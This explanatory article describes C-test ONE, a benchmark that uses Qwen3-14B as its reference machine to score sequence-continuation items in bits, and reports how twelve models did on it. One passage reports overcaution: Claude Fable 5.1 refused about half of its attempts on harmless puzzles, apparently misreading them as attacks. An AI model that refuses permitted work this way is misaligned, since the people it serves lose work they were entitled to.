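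*Kt* also describes the work needed to discover a rule. Levin's *universal search* runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a program of length *l* that runs for *t* steps after about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is *l* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*. In the example, the search takes about 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, steps.

### A language model as the reference machine

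The original C-test ran its programs on a minimal computer with no built-in knowledge, so a program for listing the English monarchs would have to spell out their names letter by letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces this computer with a language model. In the new test, C-test ONE, programs are prompts in ordinary English, so the short prompt "the kings and queens of England" can specify the same list.

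The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small open model. A prompt's length is its information in bits, calculated from the probability Qwen assigns to each token given the start of the series. The number of steps is the number of tokens Qwen processes, including its reasoning. These define difficulty relative to what the test-taker has already seen, so a series that Qwen can continue without any hint has a description length of zero.

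A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented 151 rules, and each had to pass three checks:

1. **The rule is clear.** Gemini had to produce the same series from it repeatedly. This left 107 items.
2. **The answer is unique.** The series "a, b, b, c, c" fails, because it could continue with c (the third letter three times) or with d (every letter after a twice). An item passed only if no rival rule of similar cost fitted the terms shown and then continued differently. This left 71.
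3. **Qwen can follow a description.** Given the terms shown and some description of the rule, Qwen had to produce the terms that follow, up to 20 of them. Hernández-Orallo calls this *certification*, and 51 items passed.

With certification, a weak model can examine stronger ones. Qwen only has to carry out the rule, which can be much easier than discovering it.

One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The test-taker sees 13 terms, including four tastes, and the next term should be the fifth taste, umami. Without help, Qwen went back to "sweet". The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, did not change its answer. With the hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, Qwen gave the right continuation after 1,184 tokens. The item's difficulty is the hint's 31.6 bits plus log<sub>2</sub> 1,184, which is 10.2, for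 a total of 41.8 bits.

The table compares this item with three others. Twelve models had three attempts each, so the last column is out of 36.

| What the series is about | Description Qwen needed | Difficulty, bits | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, tastes and weekdays | "5 basic tastes" | 41.8 | 14 |
| Months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered | "Month names reversed" | 50.3 | 21 |
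| Chemical elements, chosen by doubling two numbers | The whole rule | 200.7 | 6 |
| Snooker balls, with a number that takes six steps of arithmetic | The whole rule | 302.9 | 0 |

The elements item starts with the atomic numbers 1 and 3. Each step gives the symbol of the element with the smaller number, then doubles that number, starting again from the bottom when it passes 118. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling on every attempt but missed the second number. Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly all three times.

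### What twelve models scored

The models ranged from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had to give the next five terms, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five were right. Harder items usually had lower success rates. Across the 51 certified items, the rank correlation between difficulty and average success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67).

This supports the idea that rules with longer descriptions are harder to discover, but it barely tests the rest of the theory. The correlation is still −0.78 when running time is left out, because even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Just counting the characters in the simplest description of the whole series gives −0.70.

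A model's *ability* is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%, much like METR's time horizon but measured in bits instead of hours. Each 50% figure below is the midpoint of the figures in the other two columns, because the fitted curves are symmetrical.

| Model | 67% success, bits | 50% success, bits | 33% success, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 160 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 151 | 182 |
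| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 143 | 171 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 87 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Hernández-Orallo wants the test to have room for models stronger than today's. The hardest certified item is at 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls below a third at 190, which leaves 190 bits of room. But only ten items fall in this range, and none between 303 and 380. Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate in this range could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the room might start higher than 190 bits.

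Some items also look harder than they are, because Qwen may miss the simplest description. Two of the ten items combine well-known lists, such as chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. Qwen succeeded on these only with descriptions that spelled the lists out. The six strongest models solved one of the two items in 61% of their attempts and the other in 78%.

A test like this could also wrongly include items that nobody can solve. For example, the rule "encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 with this password" is short and quick to run, but its output looks random, so nobody could recover the rule from it. The test excludes such items because Qwen cannot do the encryption without running code. If the reference machine could run code, they might be included.

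The Claude results are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, possibly because its safety filters misclassified the strange series as attacks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another Claude model. The second model wrote about two fifths of the answers, so the score measures the two models together. Refusals are also a clear example of an interface hiding an ability, because they do not show whether the model could have solved the item.

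Changing the reference machine can change an item's difficulty considerably. The item about months has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, which needed only a three-word hint, but 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which both needed the whole rule. The models' abilities are much more stable. They are about 1.46 times as high when measured with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, which is like a change of units, and the three reference machines rank the twelve models almost identically. But only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten hardest items, so the top of the scale depends on one machine.

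### Scales fitted to a population of models

Hernández-Orallo also compared the models' abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Ten of the twelve models appear in the index, and the two rankings have a correlation of +0.76.

Epoch's index relies on *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and adjusts both until they fit the observed results as well as possible. In the simplest version,

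chance of success = *σ*(ability − difficulty),

where *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. If someone adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a model with an index of 150 is not twice as capable as one with 75.

The difficulties also depend on which models have taken the tests. As on the world-population scale, a problem that all of them fail gets no definite difficulty. C-test ONE, by contrast, assigns a difficulty to each problem before anyone has attempted it.

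Fitting a scale to a population also has advantages. Epoch's index can include any test that enough models have taken, whether in programming, mathematics or pictures, while C-test ONE consists entirely of series. A program could be excellent at series and useless at everything else, as Sanghi and Dowe showed with IQ tests. C-test ONE's correlation with Epoch's index is therefore important evidence that it measures something broader than skill at series. But the correlation comes from ten language models of very different strength, and almost any reasonable test would rank most of them in a similar order. It also provides no evidence about systems built in another way.

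### How many bits copies add

Because *Kt* is the logarithm of a search time, it suggests an exchange rate between copies and difficulty. Suppose that *N* copies divide a search perfectly, so that no two try the same description. Each copy then needs only

2<sup>*Kt*</sup> / *N* = 2<sup>*Kt* − log<sub>2</sub> *N*</sup>

steps, which means that *N* copies add log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. For 10,000 copies this is about 13 bits. In the time that one copy needs for a 100-bit item, 10,000 could solve a 113-bit item. Running for 88 hours instead of one, as in the Navier–Stokes run, would add another 6.5 bits.

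By this calculation, running more copies of a model is a poor substitute for using a better one. Gemini 3.8 Flash is about 16 bits behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so matching Sol would take around 65,000 copies of Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 is 73 bits behind, so it would take about 10<sup>22</sup> copies.

These numbers should not be taken literally, because models do not search this way. Sol solves about half of the items at 160 bits. Universal search with Qwen's probabilities would need about 2<sup>160</sup> steps for such an item, but Sol's replies were limited to 16,000 tokens, or about 2<sup>14</sup>. Most of Sol's ability must therefore come from recognizing what kind of rule to look for, which copying a weaker model does not provide.

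On the 71 items that passed the second check, the calculation underestimated how much Sol gained from repeated attempts and overestimated how much Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. Three attempts should add log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.6 bits, which raises the score on Sol's fitted curve by less than one percentage point. Sol averaged 59.2% per attempt and solved 67.6% of the items at least once in three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nothing because it gave the same answers every time.

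Even so, series are a favourable case for copies, because each one can check a proposed rule against the terms shown.

### How much of the scale still comes from people

C-test ONE does not use human scores, but its unit comes from human language. Qwen was trained on human-written text, so a description counts as shorter if people often write things like it. Someone from a culture that rarely mentions snooker would need more words to explain the snooker item than Qwen does.

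The correct answers can also depend on culture. One of the rival rules for the item about tastes uses the six tastes of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. The test counts umami as correct because five tastes are the simpler explanation with Qwen as the reference machine, although other numbers are possible. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and dominated by Western culture, and suggests using other reference machines for other cultures.

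The agreement between the three reference machines does not remove this dependence, because all three learned from human text. Items that need no recalled facts would be a better check. Fifteen of the 51 certified items meet this condition, although their complexity is still measured using descriptions in English. A minimal computer like the one in the original C-test would avoid human language, but someone would still have to choose that computer, and it would treat the days of the week as an arbitrary list.

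The test also gives every model the same text interface, which does not follow the principle of adapting the interface to the test-taker. Spelling months backwards, like counting the r's in "strawberry", is awkward for a model that receives tokens rather than individual letters. A system that takes in only images or radar signals could not attempt the test until someone built it an interface.

No person has taken C-test ONE, so nobody knows how many bits an average adult or an expert would reach. The results of the original C-test suggest that people could be placed on the scale, but their scores would depend heavily on the test conditions. For example, the elements item would mostly test how many atomic numbers a person remembers unless they had a periodic table and a pencil to help them look for the rule.
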